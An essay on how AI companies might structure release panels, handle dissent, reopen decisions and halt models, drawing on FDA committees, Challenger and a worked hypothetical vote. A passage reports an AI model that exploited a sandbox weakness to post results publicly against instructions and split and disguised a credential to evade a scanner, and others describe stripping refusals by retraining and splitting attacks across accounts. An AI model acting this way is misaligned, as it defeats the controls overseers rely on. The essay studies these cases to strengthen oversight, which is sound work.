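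The case for **a ban on private caucuses** rests mainly on Challenger, and a total ban might do harm because people sometimes need to speak without a customer listening. Mason said Thiokol's private discussion also brought out the relevant fact that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. Thiokol did harm by returning with a new recommendation and hiding the disagreement behind it. A panel could allow private discussion but require any group that changes its recommendation to say what new evidence led to the change. The chair should then ask each expert by name whether they agree, because a general question can be met with silence, as Reinartz's was on the Challenger teleconference.

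The evidence for **protecting dissenters** is mixed. Some staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have feared retaliation despite formal protections. Thiokol moved McDonald out of his job after he testified about Challenger. Members of Congress objected, and Thiokol reinstated him because they had power over its contracts. He went on to lead the redesign of the joint.

California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. It does not clearly protect someone who discusses a concern with an outside evaluator such as METR. A developer could close part of this gap by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each assessor, and by having the board's safety committee review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect.

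**Rules shared by competitors** address the fear that a cautious company will lose business to a careless one. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each release a model now or wait for more tests. The table gives invented payoffs in units of $100 million, with A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A releases | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Suppose developers A and B would each earn $200 million more by releasing a model early than by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn $500 million each, although each would earn $800 million if both waited. A penalty of more than $200 million for releasing early would make waiting the better choice. If regulators caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly affect this calculation.

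The evidence for shared rules in AI is still mostly theoretical, and real companies don't behave exactly as the example predicts. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, while Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. But an AI company that pauses alone has to keep deciding whether it can sustain the pause. Many OpenAI employees seem to want something firmer. Korbak and colleagues count 394 of them among the signers of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary.

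Shared rules would not remove every source of pressure to approve. NASA had no rival waiting to launch if Challenger stayed on the ground, but Thiokol's managers still gave way to NASA, their customer.

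## Who may overrule the panel, and when a decision is reopened

The release authority can usually overrule a panel, even one that withstands pressure. The best record of how often this happens comes from the FDA's committees.

### How often the FDA departs from its committees

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee recommendations with the FDA's final actions for 376 voting meetings on medical products between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 22% of cases, and it was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those.

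Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to have found the opposite. They examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, 298 of which produced a vote they could compare with the FDA's action. The two matched 88% of the time. But when the FDA departed from a vote on a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee, approving 20 drugs after a negative vote and withholding approval from only five after a positive one.

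The two studies differ mainly in how long they tracked the FDA's decisions. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote, while Daval and colleagues followed each drug until November 2022. The table shows their results for new drugs at both points.

| Disagreements over new drugs | Approved after a negative vote | Not approved after a positive vote |
|---|---|---|
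| One year after the vote | 8 | 22 |
| By November 2022 | 20 | 5 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), very close to the earlier study's figure. Most of those 22 drugs were approved later. The median approval came 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Companies often had time to produce new evidence after a negative vote, so many of these approvals did not really overrule the committee.

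The FDA approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib before trial results arrived, although committees had voted to wait for those results. It also seldom asked a committee to reconsider a drug. Only eight of the votes in the study were repeat votes on the same drug, and in six of them the committee changed from "no" to "yes". This is a good reason to hold a second meeting, since it can change the committee's advice.

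### Why agreement does not prove influence

An 88% agreement rate doesn't show that the committees changed any of the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA may find its advisers convincing, but the advisers may also be predicting what the agency was already going to do, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants. If the FDA and a committee never communicated, and each independently reached the right answer 90% of the time, they would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree in 82% of cases.

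An AI company could measure its panel's influence directly. Before each vote, the chief executive would write down a provisional decision and give it, sealed, to the board's secretary. If the provisional decision differed from the panel's recommendation in five of 20 reviews, and the chief executive followed the panel in four of those five, the panel probably influenced those four decisions. This method would miss any influence the panel had earlier, for instance if staff delayed a weak model because they expected a "no". It would still be more informative than counting how often the chief executive's final decision matched the panel's recommendation.

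### The FDA's committees in 2026

A release authority can also avoid advice by not asking for it. The FDA sent more than half of the drugs it newly approved to an advisory committee in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. The number of meetings fell again under the second Trump administration, from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said that committees on individual drugs were unnecessary.

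The FDA also went against its committees more often in 2025, on three of seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three were approvals after a negative vote. But seven votes is a small sample, and if the underlying rate were still 16%, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9% of the time.

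FDA committees on individual drugs resumed meeting on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. A consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* thought it too early to call this a return. Several more meetings followed. In June, a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had earlier declined to review (Alvarado (2026), *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In late July, the day before the Replimune vote, another rejected Capricor's evidence for a cell therapy (Fidler (2026), *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The revival may not last, because the agency has only an acting commissioner (Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

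Daval and Aaron Kesselheim argue, RAPS reported, that US law requires the FDA to hold committees on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals", so the agency can't just stop holding them. No such law stops OpenAI's leadership from deciding without its Safety Advisory Group. A company's rules should therefore list the decisions that must go to the panel.

### The aducanumab case

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers was over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen later analysed more complete data and found that patients on the high dose had declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but not in the other.

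On 6 November 2020, an FDA committee with 11 voting members considered four questions.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, viewed without regard to the negative one, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
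| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members had to set aside the failed trial when answering the first question, and eight of the 11 still voted "no". Aducanumab did best on the third question. It clearly removed amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but officials had told the committee that they were not using plaque removal as a substitute for evidence that patients benefited.

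On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab on that basis. It used accelerated approval, reasoning that removing plaques was "reasonably likely" to help patients, and gave Biogen about nine years to confirm the benefit. The committee had never discussed whether plaque removal predicted a benefit. Three of its members resigned within days. They were Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.

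In December 2022, two committees of the House of Representatives that had investigated aducanumab's approval process called it "rife with irregularities". FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, and had not properly recorded all their contacts. The agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after a three-week review. In January 2025, the health department's inspector general listed aducanumab among three drugs whose accelerated approvals raised concerns.

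By then, Biogen had abandoned aducanumab. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covered it only for patients in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that, for commercial reasons, it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody found out whether the drug works.

The FDA's reasoning about plaques now looks better than it did in 2021. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have since slowed decline modestly in large trials, and the FDA gave both full approval. These results support the reasoning, though they don't show that aducanumab would have done the same. The FDA could have put its new argument to the committee before approving aducanumab. The members might have rejected it, but the agency would have heard their objections in time to answer them.

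### Who should have the last word

The right to overrule a panel is separate from the duty to explain why. The FDA may by law overrule its panels, and it published long memos defending its decision on aducanumab. But an explanation given after the decision has limited value. When the FDA began publishing its rejection letters while holding fewer committee meetings, Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that the letters were not equivalent to the meetings, because a committee lets outsiders comment before the agency decides.

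An AI company's chief executive should answer each of the panel's reasons in writing before overruling it. If the chief executive relies on an argument the panel has not considered, the matter should go back to the panel first. A week would usually be enough for the panel to reconsider.

There are good reasons to let one person decide. A panel of experts has no special authority to decide how much risk is worth taking, and someone has to weigh its advice against matters it was not asked about. One named person is also easier to hold responsible than a nine-person panel, whose members can each blame the others. Michael Griffin, for example, launched shuttle flight STS-121 against two "no-go" votes and had to defend the choice in public the same day.

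But this argument works much better for a public official than for an executive whose company will sell the model. US rules for research on human subjects deal with a similar conflict. A university earns money and prestige from research, so its officials may not approve a study that its ethics board has refused, though they may block one that the board has approved.

Suppose a panel would approve 10% of dangerous models and a chief executive acting alone would approve 40%. If both must approve a release and their errors are independent, the company releases 4% of the dangerous models. If the panel approves 90% of safe models and the executive 98%, the company releases 88% of them. In practice, the two see much of the same evidence, so requiring both approvals would give less protection than in this example.

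A binding panel has drawbacks too. Critics of research ethics boards say members are too cautious because they take the blame when a study harms someone but not when a useful study never happens. People also have more reason to try to control who sits on a panel when its decisions are binding.

On balance, if a panel rejects the release of a much more capable model, its decision should bind the chief executive, but the board could overrule it by a recorded vote with published reasons. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership may reject the advisory group's advice, and the board can then reverse that decision. An advisory panel is enough for minor updates, and nobody should need the panel's permission to stop a model.

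### Approval on conditions

A "go" often depends on work that the company promises to finish later, as in accelerated drug approval. Patients get a promising drug years earlier, but the company earns money whether or not it finishes the confirmatory trial, and a bad result could end those sales.

The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs more than five years after accelerated approval. Only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, yet the FDA had given regular approval to 29 of the 46.

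Removing a drug can also take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the company resisted withdrawal and the FDA did not remove the drug until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and makes withdrawal quicker.

These delays happen because the approval continues unless somebody ends it. An AI panel can reverse that default by giving its approvals an end date. If it approves a release on condition that outside testers finish a study of the monitors within 60 days, the approval should expire on day 61 unless the panel has received and accepted the results. The testers should have access and funding before the release, since the company has less reason to help them afterwards.

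### Monitoring and halting a model

AI companies have one advantage over drug companies because they can watch a model in use and switch it off. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. A limited release makes problems smaller and easier to trace, provided the company has already decided what would make it stop the release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses when to reopen a decision. It requires the company to record what could undermine its justification for a release. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think the justification has been materially undermined. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable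 models, OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the report needs an update.

These rules provide for reopening the report, but not clearly for reopening the decision. The framework does not require OpenAI to restrict a model while it reassesses the risk. At the six-month check, OpenAI also will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception is weak because plans can change, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

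OpenAI has gone further than this in practice. Earlier in 2026, it paused internal use of the long-running model mentioned above. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it worked in), then posted the results on a public website, in line with the benchmark's instructions. In another, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential in two, disguised the parts and reassembled them later.

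Before restoring limited access, OpenAI improved the model's training, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion.

This is close to what a reopened decision should look like. But the replays tested the safeguards mostly on failures OpenAI already knew about, so the weeks of monitored use are better evidence. One supposedly minor miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. A panel might have asked whether OpenAI based that rating on the action or on its lucky outcome. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether the Safety Advisory Group took part in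 the decision to restore access.

A decision to stop a model also has to take effect quickly. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, OpenAI built a central system to track and halt jobs across its research infrastructure after an alert failed to trigger the expected stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails, which is the right default.

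The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. Under the procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A job could run for an hour before the 35 seconds begin, about as long as the long-running model needed to get out of its sandbox. For the most dangerous kinds of alert, the system should pause the job before staff investigate.

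### Releases that nobody can undo

When OpenAI's model posted its results publicly, staff quickly took the post down, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Publishing a model's weights has the same effect on a much larger scale, because anyone who downloads the files can run them, copy them and pass them on. The developer can no longer monitor how those copies are used, block accounts or repair a safeguard. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, but no company could shut down copies it doesn't control.

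Users can also remove the model's own safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to retrain the largest Llama 2 chat model, whose weights Meta had published, so that it rarely refused harmful requests.

The earlier decision rule shows how much this matters. Suppose again that the loss from a dangerous model is a thousand times the benefit of a safe one, and that the harm builds up evenly over two years. If the company publishes the weights, it should accept at most a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. If it keeps the model on its own servers and always discovers the danger within a month, it can withdraw it in time to prevent 23/24 of the harm, and the limit rises to about 2.3%. If it discovers the danger only half the time, the limit is just 0.19%. The ability to withdraw a model is therefore worth little without monitoring that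 detects the danger, or if the harm comes all at once, as it might with a pathogen.

A panel should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision that requires stronger evidence. It should give almost no credit to safeguards that users can remove, so the case for publishing has to rest on what the model can't do. Evaluators should test a version that experts have retrained to be dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cyberattacks.

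A company can't undo a decision to publish a model's weights, so evaluators also have to allow for better tools and training methods over the following years. The safest order is to offer the model from the company's own servers for several months and publish the weights only if that goes well. But waiting delays the benefits to researchers, who can use published weights to study a model without the developer's permission and keep working with it if the developer changes its terms. A panel should compare the model with those already available and approve it more readily if it adds little to what attackers can do.

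### Reopening triggers

A reopening trigger is an event, named in advance, that sends an approved decision back to the panel. If the panel decides what counts as serious only after something goes wrong, the people who want to keep the model running will have a strong reason to call the problem minor. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | What happens before the panel meets |
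|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail | Outside testers get dangerous help in more than 5% of attempts | The company restricts that ability |
| New ability | With new tools, the model crosses the next capability threshold | The company stops adding users |
| Serious incident | The model enters an outside system without permission | The company suspends the kind of use involved |
| Wider use | The company wants to connect the model to a new type of system | The new connection waits |
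| Surprising results | Monitors flag more cases than the panel predicted | A panel member examines them within two days |
| Time | Six months have passed | The approval lapses unless the panel renews it |

Legal reporting thresholds would be too high to use for deciding when to reopen a decision. California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A panel should also reopen its decision after a serious incident at another company if the same thing could happen with its own model.

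A trigger based on counts has to allow for chance. Suppose the panel expects four serious flags a month. A trigger of nine flags would produce a false alarm about once every four years, but if the true rate doubled, it would have only a 41% chance of catching the change in the first month. A trigger of seven would raise that chance to 69%, but would produce a false alarm about once every nine months. Seven seems better, because a false alarm takes up only one member's time.

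Someone outside the product team should check for triggers, and assessors outside the company should be able to report one directly to the panel. When the panel meets again, the model should need as many votes to stay in use as it needed for release. Otherwise, a model that could no longer win approval would stay in use. If customers depend on the model for important work, the panel can restrict it instead of withdrawing it fully.

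A "no-go" decision also needs triggers for reopening it, such as a test result that the panel named when it refused the model. Without a trigger, the panel has to wait until someone asks it to reconsider, as the six drug committees that changed their minds did.

### Scoring the panel's forecasts

Outcomes alone are a poor way to judge a panel, as the space shuttle Discovery's safe landing in 2006 illustrates. It is better to score the predictions members make before each release, such as how likely outsiders are to break the safeguards in the first 30 days.

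The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A member who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

Suppose outsiders break the safeguards after four of 20 releases. Someone who always predicts a 20% chance of a break has an average score of 0.16, where lower scores are better. A panel that said 60% before each of those four releases and 10% before the others scores 0.04, so it can tell stronger safeguards from weaker ones. A panel that said 10% every time scores 0.17, slightly worse than always saying 20%.

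The chair should also check whether events happen as often as members predict. If members give each of 40 separate events a 10% chance, about four should happen. If nine happen, the members are probably overconfident, because there would be less than a 2% chance of nine or more if their forecasts were accurate. The chair should choose the questions so that members can't pick easy ones, and someone outside the company should judge whether each event happened.

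Predictions about refused models are harder to score, since those models have no record in public use. The panel can still make predictions about a refused model's limited internal use, or about a similar model that a competitor releases. Bad scores on any of these predictions would be a strong reason to doubt the members' estimates of catastrophic risk.

The release authority should make forecasts as well. If the panel puts the chance of a serious incident at 30% and the chief executive overrules it, the chief executive should write down a different number. After a few years, the board could compare the two records and decide whether the chief executive should keep the power to overrule.

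## One release decision worked through

Existing proposals for AI boards mostly leave open how members should vote and what should happen to the minority's reasons. A hypothetical case can show how these steps fit together and which ones a company in a hurry would skip.

### What others have proposed

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the choices a company faces when it sets up a board to oversee releases or other risky decisions. It suggests that a special committee choose the first members and that the board then choose its own successors, because a company that keeps appointing members can gradually steer the board. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and the company should never remove anyone over the substance of a decision.

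Two failures show why these details matter. Google announced an ethics council and closed it a week later, after protests about some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

An outside board can bind a company by contract, but a company that ignores the board's decision usually risks only having to pay damages. The contract could also let the company's directors overrule the board by at least as large a share of votes as the board's own majority. If the board refused a release by seven votes to two, at least six of the company's seven directors would have to vote to overrule it.

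Schuett and colleagues list simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and unanimity as possible voting rules but recommend none of them, because they think the best choice depends on the board. They warn that requiring too large a majority may bias a board towards inaction. Inaction blocks a release only if the panel has to approve it first. They also ask who should see the minutes but propose no rule for written dissent.

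In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues identify two open problems with deployment decisions: how to govern internal deployment, and when a safety case is a suitable justification for a release. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies. For AI, safety cases may create a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown risks. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The review proposes no solutions and doesn't cover recording and reporting, so it contains no rule for voting or dissent.

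*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about the record. Before acting, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. A named person would answer each warning in writing. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary without the challengers' names. The paper favours the rule of the launch poll, under which one "no" is enough to stop the launch, over a voting threshold.

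### The papers and the first estimates

In this invented case, an AI company wants to sell a new model that is very good at hacking. Its nine-member panel receives the capability tests, the safeguards report and a list of what the evaluators could not test. The panel must decide whether the company should offer this version, with the safeguards described, to any paying customer for six months.

The company's board has already set the highest tolerable probability of severe harm over those six months at 0.2%, which corresponds to a loss about 500 times the benefit. Members read for four days, then each submits a sealed estimate with reasons. The estimates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5%.

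Six of the nine members put the risk below the limit. The median is 0.1%, which would allow the release, but the mean is 0.74%, which would forbid it. Other ways of combining the estimates give other results.

| Method | Combined estimate | Within the 0.2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the ninth root of the product) | 0.13% | Yes |
| Mean without the 5% estimate | 0.204% | No, just above |
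| Mean with the 5% estimate given a weight of 1/100 | 0.25% | No |
| Mean | 0.74% | No |

The mean is the right figure if each member is equally likely to be the one who is right. The median makes more sense if all nine are estimating the same thing and the extreme answers are mostly slips, such as a misplaced decimal point.

Using the mean also gives every member something close to a veto. Any member could push the mean above the limit by answering slightly more than 1.8%, even if the other eight answered zero. In this case, the 5% estimate makes up three quarters of the sum of all the estimates. With the median, the four members with the highest estimates could all have answered 100% without changing the result.

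Since the method can decide the outcome, the panel has to choose it before anyone sees an estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar choice for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. It first proposed judging the site by the median projected radiation dose for the period after 10,000 years. Its final rule (EPA, 2008) required the arithmetic mean for the whole million-year period, partly because a National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended using mean values.

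The invented panel has also chosen to use the mean of its members' estimates, because the 0.2% limit comes from comparing expected losses, and even a small chance that the most worried member is right adds to the expected loss. To prevent abuse, any member whose estimate changes the result has to explain that estimate to the others.

### Examining the 5% estimate

The 5% comes from a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. The tester explains that the safeguards judge each customer account separately, so an attacker could split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. The tester thinks there is a 50% chance that this would work and, if it did, a 10% chance of severe harm within six months. Multiplying the two gives 5%.

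None of the other members had thought of this. The panel can test the first of the two probabilities, so it asks outside testers to try the method for five days. With ordinary accounts, they get dangerous help in nine of 40 attempts. Another 40 attempts all fail under a stricter arrangement, in which the company checks each customer's identity and monitors all of an organisation's accounts together.

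The members then make new sealed estimates of the risk from public release. The median rises to 0.6% and the mean to 1.9%. Both are now well above the limit, so the panel no longer needs to choose between them, and the test was far more useful than arguing about averages would have been.

Suppose instead that the tester's 5% had rested on a different view of the world, such as a belief that hospitals and power companies repair their software so slowly that any widely available hacking tool will lead to a disaster. No five-day test could settle this. The panel should then ask whether the disagreement is real or a misunderstanding, for instance about what counts as severe harm. If it is real, the panel records the reasoning and applies the method it has already chosen. The mean stays at 0.74%, and the company does not get its public release.

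Being an outlier is not enough reason to drop the 5%. Earthquake specialists faced a similar choice when they estimated the danger to US nuclear sites. Two large studies had reached significantly different mean results, according to NRC. In one of them, an expert identified only as AE5 had a large effect on the results at rock sites. *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), a US Department of Energy standard, recommended using that study's results without AE5 because they were closer to preliminary revised figures for the department's Savannah River site. By then, AE5 had changed the model behind those results. But other experts had also revised their estimates, so the new figures don't prove that AE5 had been wrong.

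A committee of Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues later reviewed how such studies should use experts. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that the results had differed because of procedure, not technical disagreements. It calls an expert an outlier only if their view is far from everyone else's and they cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. The penetration tester meets the first condition but not the second.

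For a genuine outlier, Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking how many informed specialists would agree. If one in a hundred would, the estimate might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/9. This is sensible if the aim is to represent a scientific community, as theirs was. It is riskier for AI, where the community has little experience of the danger and may be wrong as a whole. In the invented case, the lower weight would not change the decision, because the combined estimate would still be 0.25%.

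### The vote, the dissents and the answer

The panel now considers a release to 300 vetted security organisations, under the stricter arrangement that the outside testers failed to beat. The new sealed estimates are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8%. Their mean is 0.16%, which is within the limit.

Members complete the whole ballot before anyone sees a result.

| Question | Yes | No |
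|---|---|---|
| Would vetting and monitoring prevent severe misuse? | 6 | 3 |
| Could attackers already get much the same help elsewhere? | 3 | 6 |
| Should the company make the limited release? | 7 | 2 |

The release gets the seven votes it needs, and a majority accepts vetting and monitoring as a ground for it. The panel therefore records that its approval depends on them. One of the seven supporters voted for the release only because similar help is available elsewhere. If the vetting failed, that member's reason would still apply, but the panel's approval would no longer stand.

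The penetration tester, who put the risk at 0.4%, writes one of the two dissents: "None of the 40 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 7%. I would vote 'go' after 300 attempts without a success." A former head of hospital security, who put the risk at 0.8%, writes the other: "The model will find flaws faster than hospitals can fix them, and some vetted users will leak what they find."

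The chief executive, who is the release authority, answers both objections in writing before the release. The chief executive accepts the tester's point and orders 260 more attempts. Until these are finished, only 50 organisations will get access, and the approval ends after 30 days if the panel has not received the results. The answer to the former hospital security head is less satisfying. The chief executive admits to being unable to show that the objection is wrong, notes that the combined estimate already includes it, and accepts the remaining risk.

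Each dissent also sets a condition for reopening the decision. If any of the 260 attempts succeeds, the company admits no new users and the panel meets again. If the model finds a flaw and attackers exploit it before the owner has fixed it, the company stops the model from searching that kind of system until the panel has met.

Under the rule Rosenbacke and colleagues favour, either dissent would have held up the whole release. Resolving the tester's objection would have taken a little over three weeks at the outside testers' rate of 16 attempts a day, and that delay might well have been worth it. The other dissenter named no test that would satisfy them, so one member could have blocked the model indefinitely.

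### The same decision with five days left

The full procedure takes 15 working days. Suppose that, just as the papers arrive, the company learns that a rival will launch a similar model in five days. The company's leaders want a vote by the end of the fourth day. The table shows the steps they would probably drop, in order. The order is a guess based on how long each step takes and how easily the company could promise to do it later.

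| Step | Normal time | With a rival's launch in five days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test of the 5% estimate | 5 days | Dropped first |
| Chief executive's written answer | 2 days | Dropped second, with a promise to write it after the launch |
| Written dissents | 1 day | Dropped third; members explain their votes aloud |
| Reading and private judgements | 4 days | Cut to 2 days |
| Sealed estimates and discussion | 2 days | Cut to 1 day |
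| Final estimates and ballot | 1 day | Kept |

When time is short, the panel still votes, because a ballot is quick and the company wants a result it can point to. But the outside test, which changed everyone's mind, is the first step to be dropped. That leaves the panel with only its original estimates for public release. It still refuses if it uses their mean, but if it uses the median, it approves a release whose safeguards outsiders could have beaten in nine of 40 attempts. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most when there is no time to investigate.

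The rival's launch date is not evidence of whether this company's model is safe. The launch would matter if the rival's model gave attackers the same help, but the panel can't know that until someone has tested the released model, which is a reason to wait. Following the full procedure would put the company about two weeks behind its rival. That could be expensive, though most customers who want a hacking tool for defence would probably still want one two weeks later.

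If the company can't accept such a delay, the panel could vote on a much smaller release, for example to 20 organisations that the company already works with closely. The vetting would not have been tested, but the release would depend on it less.

Before it faces a deadline, the company should decide which steps it may shorten. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which set in advance the price movement that will halt trading, so that nobody has to make that choice during a panic. They also want AI developers to publish how long they take to build a model and how long to check it. Outsiders could then easily notice if the time spent on checking fell from 15 days to four.

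### Objections to formal panels

One objection is that panels are too slow, because fifteen working days is a long time for a company that releases a model every month or two, and security teams go without a useful tool while they wait. Panel members may also become too cautious, as critics say of research ethics boards. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such caution to a surgeon keeping the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviewers to judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available, so that members are not punished for sensible risks that turned out badly.

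In the invented case, nine of the 15 days went to reading the evidence and testing the suspected weakness, which any careful decision-maker would need to do. The steps specific to a formal panel took the other six, and the company could save some of those days by bringing the panel in before training ends.

Another objection is that the numbers look far more exact than they are. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) repeats an old joke about asking 1,000 people to estimate the size of the emperor's nose. The average may look very precise even if none of them knows anything about the emperor. The invented panel could easily make the same mistake. If the tester had lowered the 5% estimate to 0.2%, the mean would have been 0.203%, which is above the limit. Lowering it to 0.1% would have made the mean 0.192%, which is below the limit, but no panel can distinguish between risks that close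 together.

Low estimates deserve particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is valid only if the argument behind it is sound, so the calculation gives little reassurance when the argument is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Suppose the six members with the lowest estimates all relied on the same argument about the safeguards. If that argument had a 2% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it were wrong, each of their estimates should rise by about 0.1 percentage points. The median would nearly double, to 0.198%. The panel should therefore question the member who wrote 0.01% as closely as the one who wrote 5%.

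A single probability also leaves out how bad the harm would be. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), part of a dispute with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, argues that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks, and that the probability of an event can behave very differently from its expected size. Two models might each have a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm, but one might cause a hundred times more harm than the other. A panel can partly address this by setting a separate, lower probability limit for the worst outcomes.

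These are good reasons to distrust the second decimal place, but not to avoid numbers altogether. Writing down 5% led the tester to explain a weakness that eight colleagues had missed. If everyone had written "low risk, some concerns", the panel might never have found it. The EPA had the same difficulty with doses hundreds of thousands of years ahead. It treated them as indicators instead of predictions, but still set a numerical limit because a licensing decision needs one. When a combined estimate falls very close to the limit, the company has the burden of proof and should provide more evidence or reduce the risk. Members can also compare options, as *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* suggests, by judging how much each safeguard would reduce the risk, which may be easier than estimating the total.

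The most serious objection is that a panel can lend credibility to a decision the company has already made. Customers and regulators may trust a release more because nine experts approved it, even if the chief executive would have released it anyway. Staff may also test a model less thoroughly if they expect the panel to catch their mistakes, a risk Schuett and colleagues mention. And the company can keep thorough records of objections that had no chance of changing the outcome.

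As a useful check, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They also want evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop a release. In the invented case, the challenge turned a public release into a limited one. But a company could manipulate this count by asking for a public release when it only wanted a limited one. Having the chief executive seal a provisional decision beforehand would make that harder, though a determined executive could lie there too.

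Formal steps can make it easier to see when an executive isn't taking the panel's advice seriously, provided that someone outside the company reads the full record, but no procedure can make the executive do so. If the panel reviews 20 releases and none of them changes, the models may all have been safe, but the board should then test the panel with a planted flaw, and replace or abolish the panel if it misses the flaw.
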